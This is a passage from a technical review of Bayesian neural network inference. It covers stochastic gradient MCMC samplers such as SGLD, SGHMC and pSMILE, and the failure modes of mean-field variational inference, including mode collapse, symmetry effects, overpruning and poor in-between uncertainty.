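| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00000625 | 0.0625 |

For a weight with a Gaussian posterior, the extra noise multiplies the variance of the samples by about one plus the ratio. At a step size of 0.0001 the samples' standard deviation is 3% too large, and at 0.01 it is 2.7 times the correct value.

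However, small steps make the chain slow. If the model is right and the prior weak, the posterior variance of this weight is about $1/(N\sigma^2) = 0.2$. A step of size 0.0001 then pulls the weight only 0.025% of the way back towards the mean, so the chain needs about 4,000 steps, or eight passes through the data, for the influence of its starting point to fall to about a third. At a step size of 0.01 it needs only 40 steps, but it samples the wrong distribution. Welling and Teh conclude that crossing the posterior takes on the order of $N/n$ steps, or about one pass through the data.

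SGLD converges to the exact posterior only if the step sizes shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit. Welling and Teh use $\epsilon_t = a(b+t)^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma$ above 0.5 and at most 1. Early on, the minibatch noise dominates and the algorithm behaves like ordinary training. Later, the injected noise dominates and the algorithm samples from the posterior. Because later samples are closer together, Welling and Teh weight each sample in proportion to its step size when averaging. The chain explores more slowly as the steps shrink, so many users stop shrinking them at a small fixed size and accept some bias.

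In the example, the injected noise and the minibatch noise are equally large at a step size of 0.0016, so one could drop the injected noise and rely on the minibatches alone. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) analysed this idea in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, assuming a quadratic loss near an optimum and constant Gaussian gradient noise. Under these assumptions, ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a fixed learning rate settles into a Gaussian distribution, and tuning the learning rate can bring that Gaussian close to the posterior. The match is poor if every weight has the same learning rate. In a correct model, the variance of a weight's gradient noise is proportional to its curvature. Higher curvature therefore strengthens both the noise and the pull back towards the optimum, and the two effects cancel, so all the weights end up with the same spread,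 whereas the posterior is narrow where the curvature is high. Mandt et al. also found, under the same assumptions, that no stochastic gradient sampler can produce more than one useful sample per pass through the data.

### Momentum with friction

If HMC uses a minibatch gradient in place of the full gradient, it no longer samples from the right distribution. *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Chen, Fox and Guestrin, 2014) proves that the gradient noise keeps raising the distribution's entropy, and the distribution drifts towards uniform. The noise acts like a random wind on a hockey puck that nothing slows down, so the puck travels further than it should. Redrawing the momentum now and then limits the drift but does not restore the right distribution.

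Their remedy, SGHMC, adds friction, as if the puck were on asphalt. With a velocity $v$ for each weight, a learning rate $\eta$ and a friction $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, each step is

$$v \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,v - \eta\,\nabla\tilde{U}(w) + \sqrt{2(\gamma - \hat{b})\,\eta}\;z, \qquad w \leftarrow w + v$$

Here $\nabla\tilde{U}$ is the minibatch estimate of $\nabla U$, and $\hat{b}$ is an estimate of the noise the minibatch already contributes. Without the last term of the velocity update, the method is gradient descent with momentum, so a user can reuse settings from ordinary training, such as a friction of 0.01 or 0.1. With a friction of 1 and $\hat{b} = 0$, the new velocity does not depend on the previous one, and the method reduces to SGLD with step size $2\eta$.

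Friction removes energy at a known rate, so the noise must put back the same amount. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.00001$, the total noise variance per step should be $2\gamma\eta$, or $2 \times 10^{-6}$. In the running example the minibatch already supplies $\eta^2 V = 2.5 \times 10^{-7}$, so the sampler should inject only the remaining $1.75 \times 10^{-6}$. The formula gives this amount when $\hat{b} = \eta V/2 = 0.0125$. If the user sets $\hat{b}$ to zero, the simplest choice, the total noise variance is 12.5% too large. SGLD has the same excess at a step size of 0.0002, which moves the weights at the same average speed, so momentum by itself does not protect against minibatch noise.

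SGHMC helps on elongated posteriors. On a two-dimensional Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, Chen and colleagues found that SGHMC estimated the covariance more accurately than SGLD and produced less correlated samples. In a small network on MNIST, it also reached a low test error much sooner than SGLD. On a film recommendation task, the two had nearly equal RMSEs of 0.8411 and 0.8412, both lower than plain gradient descent's 0.8538.

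### Step sizes that differ between weights and over time

A single step size also has to suit every weight. Suppose one weight has a posterior standard deviation of 0.01 and another has 1. SGLD becomes unstable for the narrow weight at step sizes above 0.0004. At a stable step size of 0.0001, the effect of the wide weight's starting value takes about 20,000 steps to fade.

Diagonal preconditioning gives each weight its own step size. Li and colleagues' *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks* (2015) keeps a running average $v_j$ of each weight's squared minibatch gradient, as the optimiser RMSprop does, and computes

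$$G_j = \frac{1}{\lambda + \sqrt{v_j}}$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant. The update then multiplies the gradient by $G_j$ and the variance of the injected noise by the same $G_j$, which keeps them in balance. If gradient noise dominates $v_j$ and follows the curvature, as in a correct model, $G_j$ is 100 times larger for the wide weight than for the narrow one, and the wide weight forgets its start in about 200 steps instead of 20,000. A perfect correction would need a factor of 10,000. Strictly, the update also needs a term for the way $G_j$ changes as the weights move, but large-scale implementations usually drop it.

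Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, vary the step size over time instead. Their concern is that a chain with small steps stays near one mode. For a run of $K$ steps in $C$ cycles, each of length $L = \lceil K/C \rceil$, the step size at step $k$ is

$$\epsilon_k = \frac{\epsilon_0}{2}\left[\cos\left(\frac{\pi \,\mathrm{mod}(k-1,\,L)}{L}\right) + 1\right]$$

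In a run of 1,000 steps with four cycles, the step size starts at $\epsilon_0$, falls to half of that after 125 steps, approaches zero at step 250 and then jumps back to $\epsilon_0$. The first part of each cycle is for exploration, with the temperature set to zero, so the update has no injected noise and the method is plain optimisation. In the rest of the cycle, the temperature is 1 and the method collects samples.

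The share of the cycle spent exploring affects accuracy. Sampling begins at 85% of the peak step size if exploration takes up a quarter of the cycle, and at about 10% if it takes up 80%. Researchers dispute whether the jumps carry the chain to new modes. *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) found that they do not necessarily do so.

### Is the accept-reject test worth its cost?

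SGLD, SGHMC and their cyclical versions share the following errors.

| Source of error | Effect | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite steps | Wrong spread, even with exact gradients | Smaller steps |
| Minibatch noise | Usually too much spread | Smaller steps, larger batches, a noise estimate |
| No accept-reject test | Nothing corrects the two errors above | Occasional tests on the full data |
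| Too few samples | Noisy averages and missed regions | Longer runs, more chains |

Smaller steps reduce the first two errors but make the last one worse. Zhang and colleagues prove that the bias of cyclical SGLD is at most on the order of $1/(\epsilon_0 K) + \epsilon_0$, where $\epsilon_0$ is the starting step size and $K$ is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, this bound is smallest when $\epsilon_0 = 1/\sqrt{K}$. It is then about $2/\sqrt{K}$, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many steps. The proof does not cover the exploration stage.

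An accept-reject test would correct the errors from finite steps and minibatch noise, but each test needs the likelihood of the whole data set. Chen and colleagues note that testing every few steps cancels the computational savings from minibatches, while testing after long runs leads to frequent rejections, each of which wastes all the gradients computed since the last test. Samplers such as SGHMC cannot use the test at all in their standard form, because the reverse of a step has probability zero and the test would reject everything. Garriga-Alonso and Fortuin's *Exact Langevin Dynamics with Stochastic Gradients* (2021) solves this last problem by discretising the motion differently, so that the acceptance probability is always positive. Its sampler can take many minibatch steps before a single exact test.

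The test works poorly for modern networks because they have so many weights, and each one adds a small error to the total energy. According to *Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms with sequential proposals* (2019), the average energy error of an HMC trajectory over $d$ independent, identical weights grows in proportion to $\epsilon^4 d$, and HMC is most efficient when it accepts about 65% of proposals. A network with 10,000 times as many weights therefore needs steps ten times smaller to keep the same acceptance rate. If each of 11 million weights contributes 0.000001 nats of error, the total is 11 nats and the test accepts about 2% of proposals, even though no single weight's distribution is noticeably wrong.

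Sommer and Rügamer (2026) conclude in *Position* that strict correction is not worthwhile for neural networks. They argue that when steps are reasonably small, a poor starting point and too few samples do more harm than the step size. Both also worked on pSMILE, a sampler described below that omits this correction.

The most direct evidence comes from Izmailov and colleagues, who ran their image classifier with four step sizes for 50 iterations each. They kept every proposal and recorded how often the accept-reject test would have accepted them.

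| Step size | Average acceptance probability | Test log-likelihood without the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 72.2% | −0.331 |
| 0.00005 | 46.3% | −0.3406 |
| 0.0001 | 22.2% | −0.3407 |
| 0.0005 | 12.5% | −0.895 |

Skipping the test did serious damage only at the largest step size. The acceptance probability halved between the second and third rows, but the predictions hardly changed, which supports Sommer and Rügamer. However, these runs used full-data gradients, so they had no minibatch noise, and test log-likelihood is a poor guide to how close the samples are to the posterior. Skipping the test looks reasonable for ordinary predictions with small steps. A reference posterior still needs the test, because without it nobody can tell how much of a difference between two methods comes from bias in the reference.

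### Sampling at constant energy

Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, take up the idea of letting minibatches supply all the noise, but with a different kind of motion. HMC changes its energy whenever it draws a new momentum. Microcanonical dynamics, named after the physics of isolated systems, stays at one energy throughout. Its inventors chose the energy function so that the time spent at each weight setting still comes out proportional to the posterior. In the full-data version the motion is

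$$dw = u\,dt, \qquad du = (I - uu^\top)\left(\frac{\nabla \log p(w|D)}{d-1}\,dt + \kappa\,dW\right)$$

The unit vector $u$ is the direction of travel, $d$ is the number of weights, and $dW$ is random noise of strength $\kappa$. The matrix $I - uu^\top$ removes the part of the push that points along $u$, so the gradient and the noise can change the network's direction but not its speed. Noise in the gradient therefore cannot add energy, and friction is unnecessary. Earlier work by Robnik and Seljak, who are also on the pSMILE team, had shown that noise of any strength leaves the posterior unchanged, as long as it is equally strong in every direction.

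Minibatch noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Because $u$ must keep its length of 1, random kicks to it also produce a systematic push, whose size depends on how the sum $\sum_j \kappa_j^2 u_j^2$ changes as $u$ turns, where $\kappa_j$ is the noise strength for weight $j$. If all the strengths are equal, the sum is the same for every direction and the push vanishes. With two weights whose noise variances are 4 and 1, the sum varies between 1 and 4, and the push does not vanish. Sommer and colleagues prove that when the noise strengths are unequal, the sampler no longer has the posterior as its stationary distribution. Their proof applies to the limit of very small steps, and they give only a sketch for finite steps.

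Their fix is to rescale the weights so that the noise looks even. The sampler keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its standard deviation $\sigma_j$, in which each new minibatch counts for 1%, and it moves in the coordinates

$$w'_j = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,\sigma_j}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}\,w_j$$

If the gradient noise has standard deviation 3 for one weight and 1 for another, the scaling factors are 1.34 and 0.45. Changing coordinates divides each weight's gradient by its factor, so both weights now have noise with standard deviation 2.24. The rescaling ignores correlations between the noise in different weights and changes in the noise as the network moves, so some bias remains.

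Large networks brought a different problem, because trajectories diverged unless the step size was just right. Exact motion conserves energy, so any change in energy during a step measures the numerical error. The sampler tracks the mean and standard deviation of these changes and fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed distribution for positive numbers, to their absolute size. If a step's energy change is above the 98th percentile of the fit, the sampler undoes the step and resets the momentum to zero. The step size shrinks by 2% if the change is above roughly the 93rd percentile and grows by 2% if it is below about the 3rd. Shrinking is more likely than growing, which favours stability.

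Undoing the worst steps resembles an accept-reject test, but it involves no probabilities and does not make the samples exact. Without this step, an 11-million-weight image classifier that used the tuner but not the rescaling reached only 10% accuracy, the level of guessing, instead of 91%. The method that combines the rescaling and the tuner is called pSMILE, and Sommer and colleagues tested it on image and language networks with up to 22 million weights.

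To measure bias directly they used three 10-dimensional distributions whose true moments are known. One is a Gaussian whose variances range from 0.01 to 100, another (Rosenbrock) is a set of curved, banana-shaped ridges, and the third (Neal's funnel) is very narrow at one end and wide at the other. They added artificial gradient noise, larger than the gradient itself, in four forms: equal for all weights, different for each weight, correlated between weights, and varying with position. Each method ran ten chains of a million samples. The bias is the squared error in the average of $w^2$ divided by the true variance of $w^2$:

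$$b^2 = \frac{\left(\overline{w^2}_{\text{samples}} - \mathbb{E}[w^2]\right)^2}{\text{Var}(w^2)}$$

For a Gaussian weight, a bias of 0.04 means the estimated variance is off by about 28%, and a bias of 0.19 means it is off by about 62%. The table leaves out the tuner, which these small problems did not need.

| Target | Noise | SGLD | SGHMC | Constant energy, no rescaling | Constant energy, rescaled |
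|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Equal | 0.033 | 0.095 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Gaussian | Different | 0.184 | 0.186 | 0.245 | 0.038 |
| Gaussian | Correlated | 0.189 | 0.235 | 0.502 | 0.055 |
| Gaussian | Varying | 0.328 | 0.331 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| Rosenbrock | Equal | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Rosenbrock | Different | 0.085 | 0.160 | 0.302 | 0.046 |
| Rosenbrock | Correlated | 0.074 | 0.085 | 0.265 | 0.070 |
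| Rosenbrock | Varying | 0.079 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.052 |
| Funnel | Equal | 0.141 | 0.128 | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Funnel | Different | 0.063 | 0.077 | 0.283 | 0.042 |
| Funnel | Correlated | 0.147 | 0.138 | 0.453 | 0.004 |
| Funnel | Varying | 0.241 | 0.218 | 0.023 | 0.012 |

The funnel rows give the largest bias over the ten dimensions, and the other rows give the average. The results closely match the theory. Without rescaling, the constant-energy sampler has a very small bias under equal noise but does worse than SGLD and SGHMC when the noise differs between weights or is correlated. Rescaling slightly increases the bias under equal noise and reduces it in most other cases. The rescaled sampler has a lower bias than SGLD and SGHMC in all nine cases with uneven noise, though on Rosenbrock with correlated noise the gap to SGLD is within the estimation uncertainty.

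All the minibatch-style samplers are still far from exact. On the Gaussian, the full-gradient version of the constant-energy sampler has a bias of 0.0001, hundreds of times smaller than the rescaled sampler's bias under uneven noise. Sommer and colleagues also chose each method's step size by searching for the lowest bias against the known answer, which is impossible for a real network. The SGLD and SGHMC samplers in this comparison had no preconditioning, so the table doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from constant-energy motion and how much from rescaling the weights.

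## What can a factorised Gaussian not represent?

A factorised Gaussian can represent neither correlations between weights nor multiple modes. How much this harms its predictions depends on the input, the network's width and depth, and which factorised Gaussian the training objective favours.

### Correlated weights

Suppose the posterior over two weights is a Gaussian in which each weight has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. This can happen in linear regression if each weight has a prior variance of 1.9 and every training input is a multiple of (1, −1). The data then determine the difference between the weights fairly well but carry no information about their sum.

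Let $P$ be the inverse of the posterior's covariance matrix. Up to a constant, the KL divergence to the posterior from a factorised Gaussian with the right mean is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(P_{jj}\,\sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)$$

This is smallest when $\sigma_j^2 = 1/P_{jj}$, which in the example is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, the variance of one weight when the other is fixed. Mean-field inference captures how far each weight can move on its own, but misses the much larger movements that the two weights can make together.

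The output for an input $(x_1, x_2)$ is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its variance depends on the input:

| Input | True variance | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.19 |
| (1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.38 |

For an input that adds the weights, the fitted variance is a tenth of the true value, and for one that subtracts them, it is almost twice the true value. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which mean-field variance is too low on average but too high along the direction in which the data lie, here the multiples of (1, −1). The fit can thus overstate uncertainty on familiar inputs and understate it on unfamiliar ones. Down-weighting the KL term narrows $q$, which reduces the overestimate but worsens the underestimate. Halving both weight variances in the example gives 0.19 for (1,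 −1), where the true variance is 0.2, but also 0.19 for (1, 1), where it is 3.8.

An approximation can represent some correlations between weights with fewer parameters than a factorised Gaussian needs. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) writes each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and puts independent Gaussians on their entries, so weights that share thin-matrix entries become correlated. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and thin matrices of width 10, this takes 40,000 parameters instead of two million. But Yao and colleagues compared approximations with HMC on small problems and found that methods built to model correlations matched HMC no better than simpler ones. They suspect that the true posteriors lacked the correlations those methods can express.

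### Separate modes

Suppose that a single weight has a posterior made of two equal Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −5 and 5. If $q$ matches the Gaussian at 5, its density there is twice the posterior's, because the other half of the posterior's probability lies around −5. The KL divergence is therefore $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. The best Gaussian centred on zero has a standard deviation of about 4.2 and a KL divergence of about 3.3 nats. The optimal $q$ covers only one mode, so its variance is 1, while the posterior's is 26.

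The direction of the KL divergence explains this. $\text{KL}[q\,\|\,p]$ averages $\log(q/p)$ over weights drawn from $q$. Samples from the broad Gaussian often fall near zero, where its density is about 60,000 times the posterior's and the log ratio is 11. Samples from the narrow Gaussian never fall near −5, so the missing mode affects the average only through the factor of two in $q/p$. Even with a hundred equally likely modes, keeping only one adds just $\log 100 = 4.6$ nats.

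The opposite divergence, $\text{KL}[p\,\|\,q]$, averages over weights drawn from the posterior, half of which lie near −5. It is much lower for the broad fit, a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 26, than for the narrow one (0.94 nats against 24.3). Using it directly would require samples from the posterior, which variational inference is meant to avoid.

Allowing each weight a distribution of any shape only partly solves the problem. In *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025) derive bounds on how much probability the best factorised distribution gives to each of two well-separated components. They show that collapse onto one component depends on where the two lie. If the posterior over two weights has modes at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), a factorised distribution can cover both by giving the first weight two peaks. If the modes are at (−5, −5)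 and (5, 5), giving both weights two peaks puts half of the probability at (−5, 5) and (5, −5), where the posterior has almost none. They propose adding a rotation, which can line the modes up with an axis.

Another remedy is to fit a flattened version of the posterior first and sharpen it gradually. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) proves that a suitable schedule avoids collapse on a mixture of two Gaussians. The approximating family in that proof can represent both modes, unlike a mean-field family with one Gaussian per weight.

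Missing a mode harms predictions only if the networks there behave differently from those the approximation covers. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer, whose weights they restricted to 200,000 random candidates. This let them compute the predictive distribution exactly, and they found that it could have several separate peaks. They then built 1,000 candidates designed to fit the training data equally well, and these also gave different predictions. They note that the gaps between the peaks might fill in with a continuous prior, but an approximation based on one good candidate would still be too certain.

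### Copies of the same network

Many modes are copies of one another, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but not the function. A large network has an enormous number of such copies. An approximation can leave out copies without harming predictions, but copies that lie close together cause problems.

*Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues, 2024) fitted a Gaussian to an equal mixture of two Gaussians of variance 1, starting the fit at one of them. When their centres were less than about 5 apart, the fitted mean settled halfway between them, and the fit was wider than either. The modes in the earlier example are 10 apart, so the fit stays at one. The paper also proves that in a network with one hidden layer, the distance from any weight setting to its nearest copy, relative to the size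 of the weights, shrinks towards zero as the layer widens.

A network halfway between two copies is often a bad one. Their smallest example is

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_1x) + \text{ReLU}(w_2x)$$

where ReLU is the function that turns negative values into zero. If the data follow $\alpha|x|$, the two best settings are $(\alpha, -\alpha)$ and $(-\alpha, \alpha)$. The setting halfway between them is (0, 0), which outputs zero for every input.

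Their remedy averages $q$ over all reorderings of the hidden units. Drawing from this average gives the same functions as drawing from $q$, so only the training objective changes. The objective gains a term that is largest when $q$ does not overlap with its reordered copies, and they estimate this term from a few random reorderings. On MNIST, accuracy rose from 88.38% to 88.41% with 5 hidden units and from 95.43% to 95.55% with 30. The gain is small but grows with width, consistent with their theory. The estimate also becomes noisier as networks grow, which has limited the method to small ones.

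Other symmetries are continuous. Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, analyse a linear model whose output is the average of $K$ weights plus noise. Raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount does not change the output, so the data constrain only the sum of the weights. They scale the prior so that the output's prior variance, $\sigma_0^2$, is the same for every $K$. With $N$ examples and noise variance $\sigma_y^2$, their formulas give these variances for the output before noise:

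$$\text{exact: } \frac{1}{1/\sigma_0^2 + N/\sigma_y^2} \qquad\qquad \text{mean-field: } \frac{1}{1/\sigma_0^2 + N/(K\sigma_y^2)}$$

The mean-field variance is what the exact posterior would have with only $N/K$ examples. With ten examples, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the exact variance is 0.0099 however many weights there are. The mean-field variance returns to the prior's:

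| Number of weights | Exact variance | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.91 |

Kurle and colleagues trace this to an extra penalty in the ELBO. For any factorised fit, one can construct a second distribution that also covers all the shifts that leave the output unchanged. The two have the same expected log-likelihood, but the factorised fit's ELBO is lower by the KL divergence between them. This "invariance gap" is zero when the fit equals the prior. For a factorised fit that gives the exact predictive distribution, it grows in proportion to $K - 1$.

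In the example, if all ten observations equal 1, the gap is about 1.8 nats for each additional weight, or 179 nats for 100 weights. Fitting the data can raise the expected log-likelihood by at most 100 nats over the prior's, so a factorised fit that predicts correctly has a lower ELBO than the prior. Every unit in a neural network has the same kind of symmetry at each data point, but Kurle and colleagues have no efficient way to compute the gap for a network.

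### Wide networks and switched-off units

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, prove a similar collapse for networks with non-linear units. The theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth, under these conditions:

- The activation function is odd, meaning that $\phi(-a) = -\phi(a)$, and its slope is bounded. Tanh qualifies, and a more general version covers the sigmoid, which is odd apart from a constant.
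- Every weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the network divides each hidden layer's contribution by $\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the width.
- The noise is Gaussian with constant variance, and the data set is fixed.

As the network gets wider, the predictive distribution of any optimal mean-field fit converges to that of the prior, while the exact posterior's predictions still depend on the data.

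The proof uses the same limit as the earlier example of a million-weight network: the best fit's KL divergence from the prior cannot exceed the improvement in fit that the data allow. This limit does not depend on the width. The effect that a given KL divergence can have on the output, however, shrinks as the network widens. With one hidden layer and an input $x$ of $D$ numbers, the fitted mean can differ from the prior mean by at most

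$$\frac{2}{3}\sqrt{\frac{1 + \|x\|^2/D}{M}}\;\,\text{KL}[q\,\|\,p]$$

An odd activation function matters because it gives hidden units an average output of zero when their weights are centred on zero. To move the network's mean, $q$ has to shift the weights in both layers. As the mean and variance at the training inputs approach the prior's, the improvement in fit that could offset a KL divergence from the prior disappears, and with Gaussian noise the KL divergence goes to zero.

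The bound is loose. With a KL divergence of 100 nats and $\|x\|^2/D = 1$, it guarantees that the mean is within 0.1 of the prior's only when the network has about 890,000 hidden units. In practice, collapse happens at much smaller widths. Coker and colleagues fitted two training points with outputs −1 and 1, and found the fitted mean within about 0.01 of the prior's at widths above 1,000. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, also saw wide sigmoid networks revert to the prior.

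The theorem does not extend to ReLU. For activation functions that are not odd, Coker and colleagues construct data sets on which the optimal fit stays away from the prior. Their ReLU networks still fitted the data less well as they got wider.

In narrower networks, the KL term can switch off individual units instead. In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) fitted a network with 50 tanh units to a small Boston house-price dataset with 13 inputs. For 39 of the units, the approximate posterior was concentrated near zero for the output weight and equal to the prior for the input weights.

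The KL term explains this. If each weight of an active unit contributes 1.85 nats, like the earlier example weight, the unit's 13 input weights and its output weight together contribute about 26 nats. If the output weight instead has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, it contributes 4.1 nats under the same prior. The input weights then no longer affect the output, so they can return to the prior, where they contribute nothing. Leaving the output weight at the prior too would remove the 4.1 nats, but it would add noise to every prediction.

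Trippe and Turner also checked whether poor optimisation was the cause. They generated data from a network with known weights and started the fit at those weights with very small variances. Units still switched off, and more did so with fewer data. Under Bayesian inference, most output weights should be highly uncertain when data are few, but the fit concentrated them tightly around zero. Blundell and colleagues had earlier removed 98% of a network's weights, raising its MNIST error only from 1.24% to 1.39%. Trippe and Turner suggest that this apparent success was also a symptom of overpruning.

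Making $q$ more flexible by allowing correlations within each layer gave a worse test log-likelihood than the factorised Gaussian on five of six small data sets and about the same on the sixth. This comparison is not entirely fair, because Trippe and Turner could use a technique for reducing gradient noise only on the factorised Gaussian. Fixing all the variances at one value, which prevents units from switching off, was the most consistently good variational choice.

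### Between two clusters of data

If the training data form two clusters, a sensible model should be less certain between them than at either one. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that a factorised Gaussian often cannot do this when the network has a single hidden layer of ReLU units. Take two inputs $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ and a point $\mathbf{r}$ on the line segment between them. The theorem applies in either of two cases:

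- The segment passes through the origin, and $\mathbf{r}$ is closer to the origin than $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ are.
- The segment crosses a plane on which one input coordinate is zero, at a right angle, and $\mathbf{r}$ is closer to that plane than $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ are.

The variance of the network's output $f$ then satisfies

$$\text{Var}[f(\mathbf{r})] \le \text{Var}[f(\mathbf{p})] + \text{Var}[f(\mathbf{q})]$$

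If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it is at most about 0.14 on the part of the line between them where the bound applies, however wide the gap. The bound follows from the family of distributions alone, so a better optimiser, a different prior or an objective other than the ELBO cannot remove it.

The main step of the proof is short. Hold the first layer's weights fixed, and let $a_i(x)$ be the input to hidden unit $i$, $v_i$ its output weight and $b$ the constant added to the output. Because the output weights are independent, the variance of the output is

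$$\sum_i \text{Var}[v_i]\,\text{ReLU}(a_i(x))^2 + \text{Var}[b]$$

Each term is a convex function of $x$, so the sum is also convex and cannot bulge upwards between two points. Correlated output weights would add cross terms, which can be negative and allow a bulge. Uncertainty in the first layer adds a second part that is not convex, but Foong and colleagues show that it is restricted enough for the bound to hold.

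The workshop paper *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) illustrates this limitation with two hidden units and two data points. The function has kinks, and it can fit both points with the kinks in many different positions, so the true posterior is uncertain between the points. Moving a kink while still fitting both points requires several weights to change together, which a factorised Gaussian cannot represent because it treats the weights as independent.

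The exact posterior does not have this limitation. Foong and colleagues compared a 50-unit network under HMC with an infinitely wide network, whose exact predictions can be calculated from a formula, on two clusters of two-dimensional inputs. The two networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable, and both were much less certain between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference was as confident between the clusters as at them.

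### Does depth make up for the missing correlations?

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue in *Liberty or Depth* that the factorised form matters much less in deep networks. Predictions depend on products of weights from different layers, and these products can be correlated even if the weights are independent. Suppose $a$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are independent with mean 1 and variances 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. Then $ab_1$ and $ab_2$ have a correlation of 0.77 because they share the factor $a$.

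For networks without non-linear units, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the product of three or more factorised weight matrices can have a non-zero covariance between every pair of entries. Two matrices are not enough, because entries of their product that share neither a row nor a column depend on entirely different weights. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that three factorised matrices can reproduce a matrix-variate Gaussian, a common structured approximation. They do not prove that three matrices can reproduce any covariance. That is implausible because, for layers of 100 units, three factorised matrices have 60,000 parameters, while one matrix with a full covariance has about 50 million. They extend the result on non-zero covariances to networks with piecewise-linear units, but only around a given input and only if the units never output exactly zero over a whole region, which excludes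 ReLU.

Their strongest theorem is that a factorised network with two hidden layers can approximate any posterior predictive distribution arbitrarily closely at each input, provided that the second layer is wide enough and the target distribution is smooth enough. This strengthens a theorem of Foong and colleagues, who show that two hidden layers of ReLU units can match any continuous mean and any continuous variance. In that earlier proof, two units in the second hidden layer compute the desired mean and standard deviation almost without noise, and the output weight of the unit that computes the standard deviation has mean 0 and variance 1.

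Both theorems show that a good factorised distribution exists, but not that maximising the ELBO finds it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their construction needs very small weight variances and perhaps very wide layers, which may give it a very low ELBO. Coker and colleagues show that, for wide networks with odd activation functions, the distribution with the highest ELBO is close to the prior even though better ones exist.

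Foong and colleagues tested deeper networks on the two clusters. At 300 points along the line joining the clusters, they divided the standard deviation of the infinitely wide network's exact predictions by the standard deviation of the approximation's predictions. The ratio was close to 1 for HMC with one or two hidden layers. For mean-field inference, the ratio often reached about 10 between the clusters and was somewhat below 1 at the data, and adding layers did not help. They then started the optimiser at a factorised distribution that already had the right uncertainty in the gap. Maximising the ELBO removed that uncertainty, so the objective was at least partly responsible for the loss of uncertainty in these networks.

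The error also affected decisions about which points to label. In an experiment on ship propulsion data with 14 inputs, Foong and colleagues started with five labelled points and had an algorithm add 50 more, each time choosing the point where the model was least certain. They compared this with choosing points at random. The table gives the test RMSE, where a model that always predicts the average scores about 1.

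| Hidden layers | Mean-field, chosen | Mean-field, random | Exact (infinite width), chosen | Exact (infinite width), random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

With one hidden layer, choosing points by their mean-field uncertainty was six times worse than choosing at random, because the algorithm never picked points from many of the clusters, including all those nearest the centre of the data. Adding layers reduced the harm, but even with four layers, choosing by mean-field uncertainty was no better than chance.

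Farquhar and colleagues reply that these are small regression problems, and that the one-layer theorem weakens quickly as the number of input dimensions grows. With ten input dimensions, it allows the variance inside a region to be 1,024 times the average at its corners. The theorem also does not limit the uncertainty of classification decisions. In their own one-dimensional example, a network with three hidden layers became less certain between two clusters, but its uncertainty increased less than HMC's, and only after they had tuned the balance between prior and data.

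Their evidence that deep posteriors have nearly factorised modes is observational. They ran HMC on networks with about 1,000 weights that classified points from two interlocking crescents. They then fitted two Gaussians to the samples from a single mode, one with correlations between weights and one without. Leaving out the correlations made the fit much worse with one hidden layer, but the difference shrank rapidly with depth. However, they started every chain at the optimum of a mean-field fit, which may favour modes that suit a factorised Gaussian. The samples from the deepest ReLU networks were also less reliable, with accuracy falling from 99% with one hidden layer to 75% with ten.

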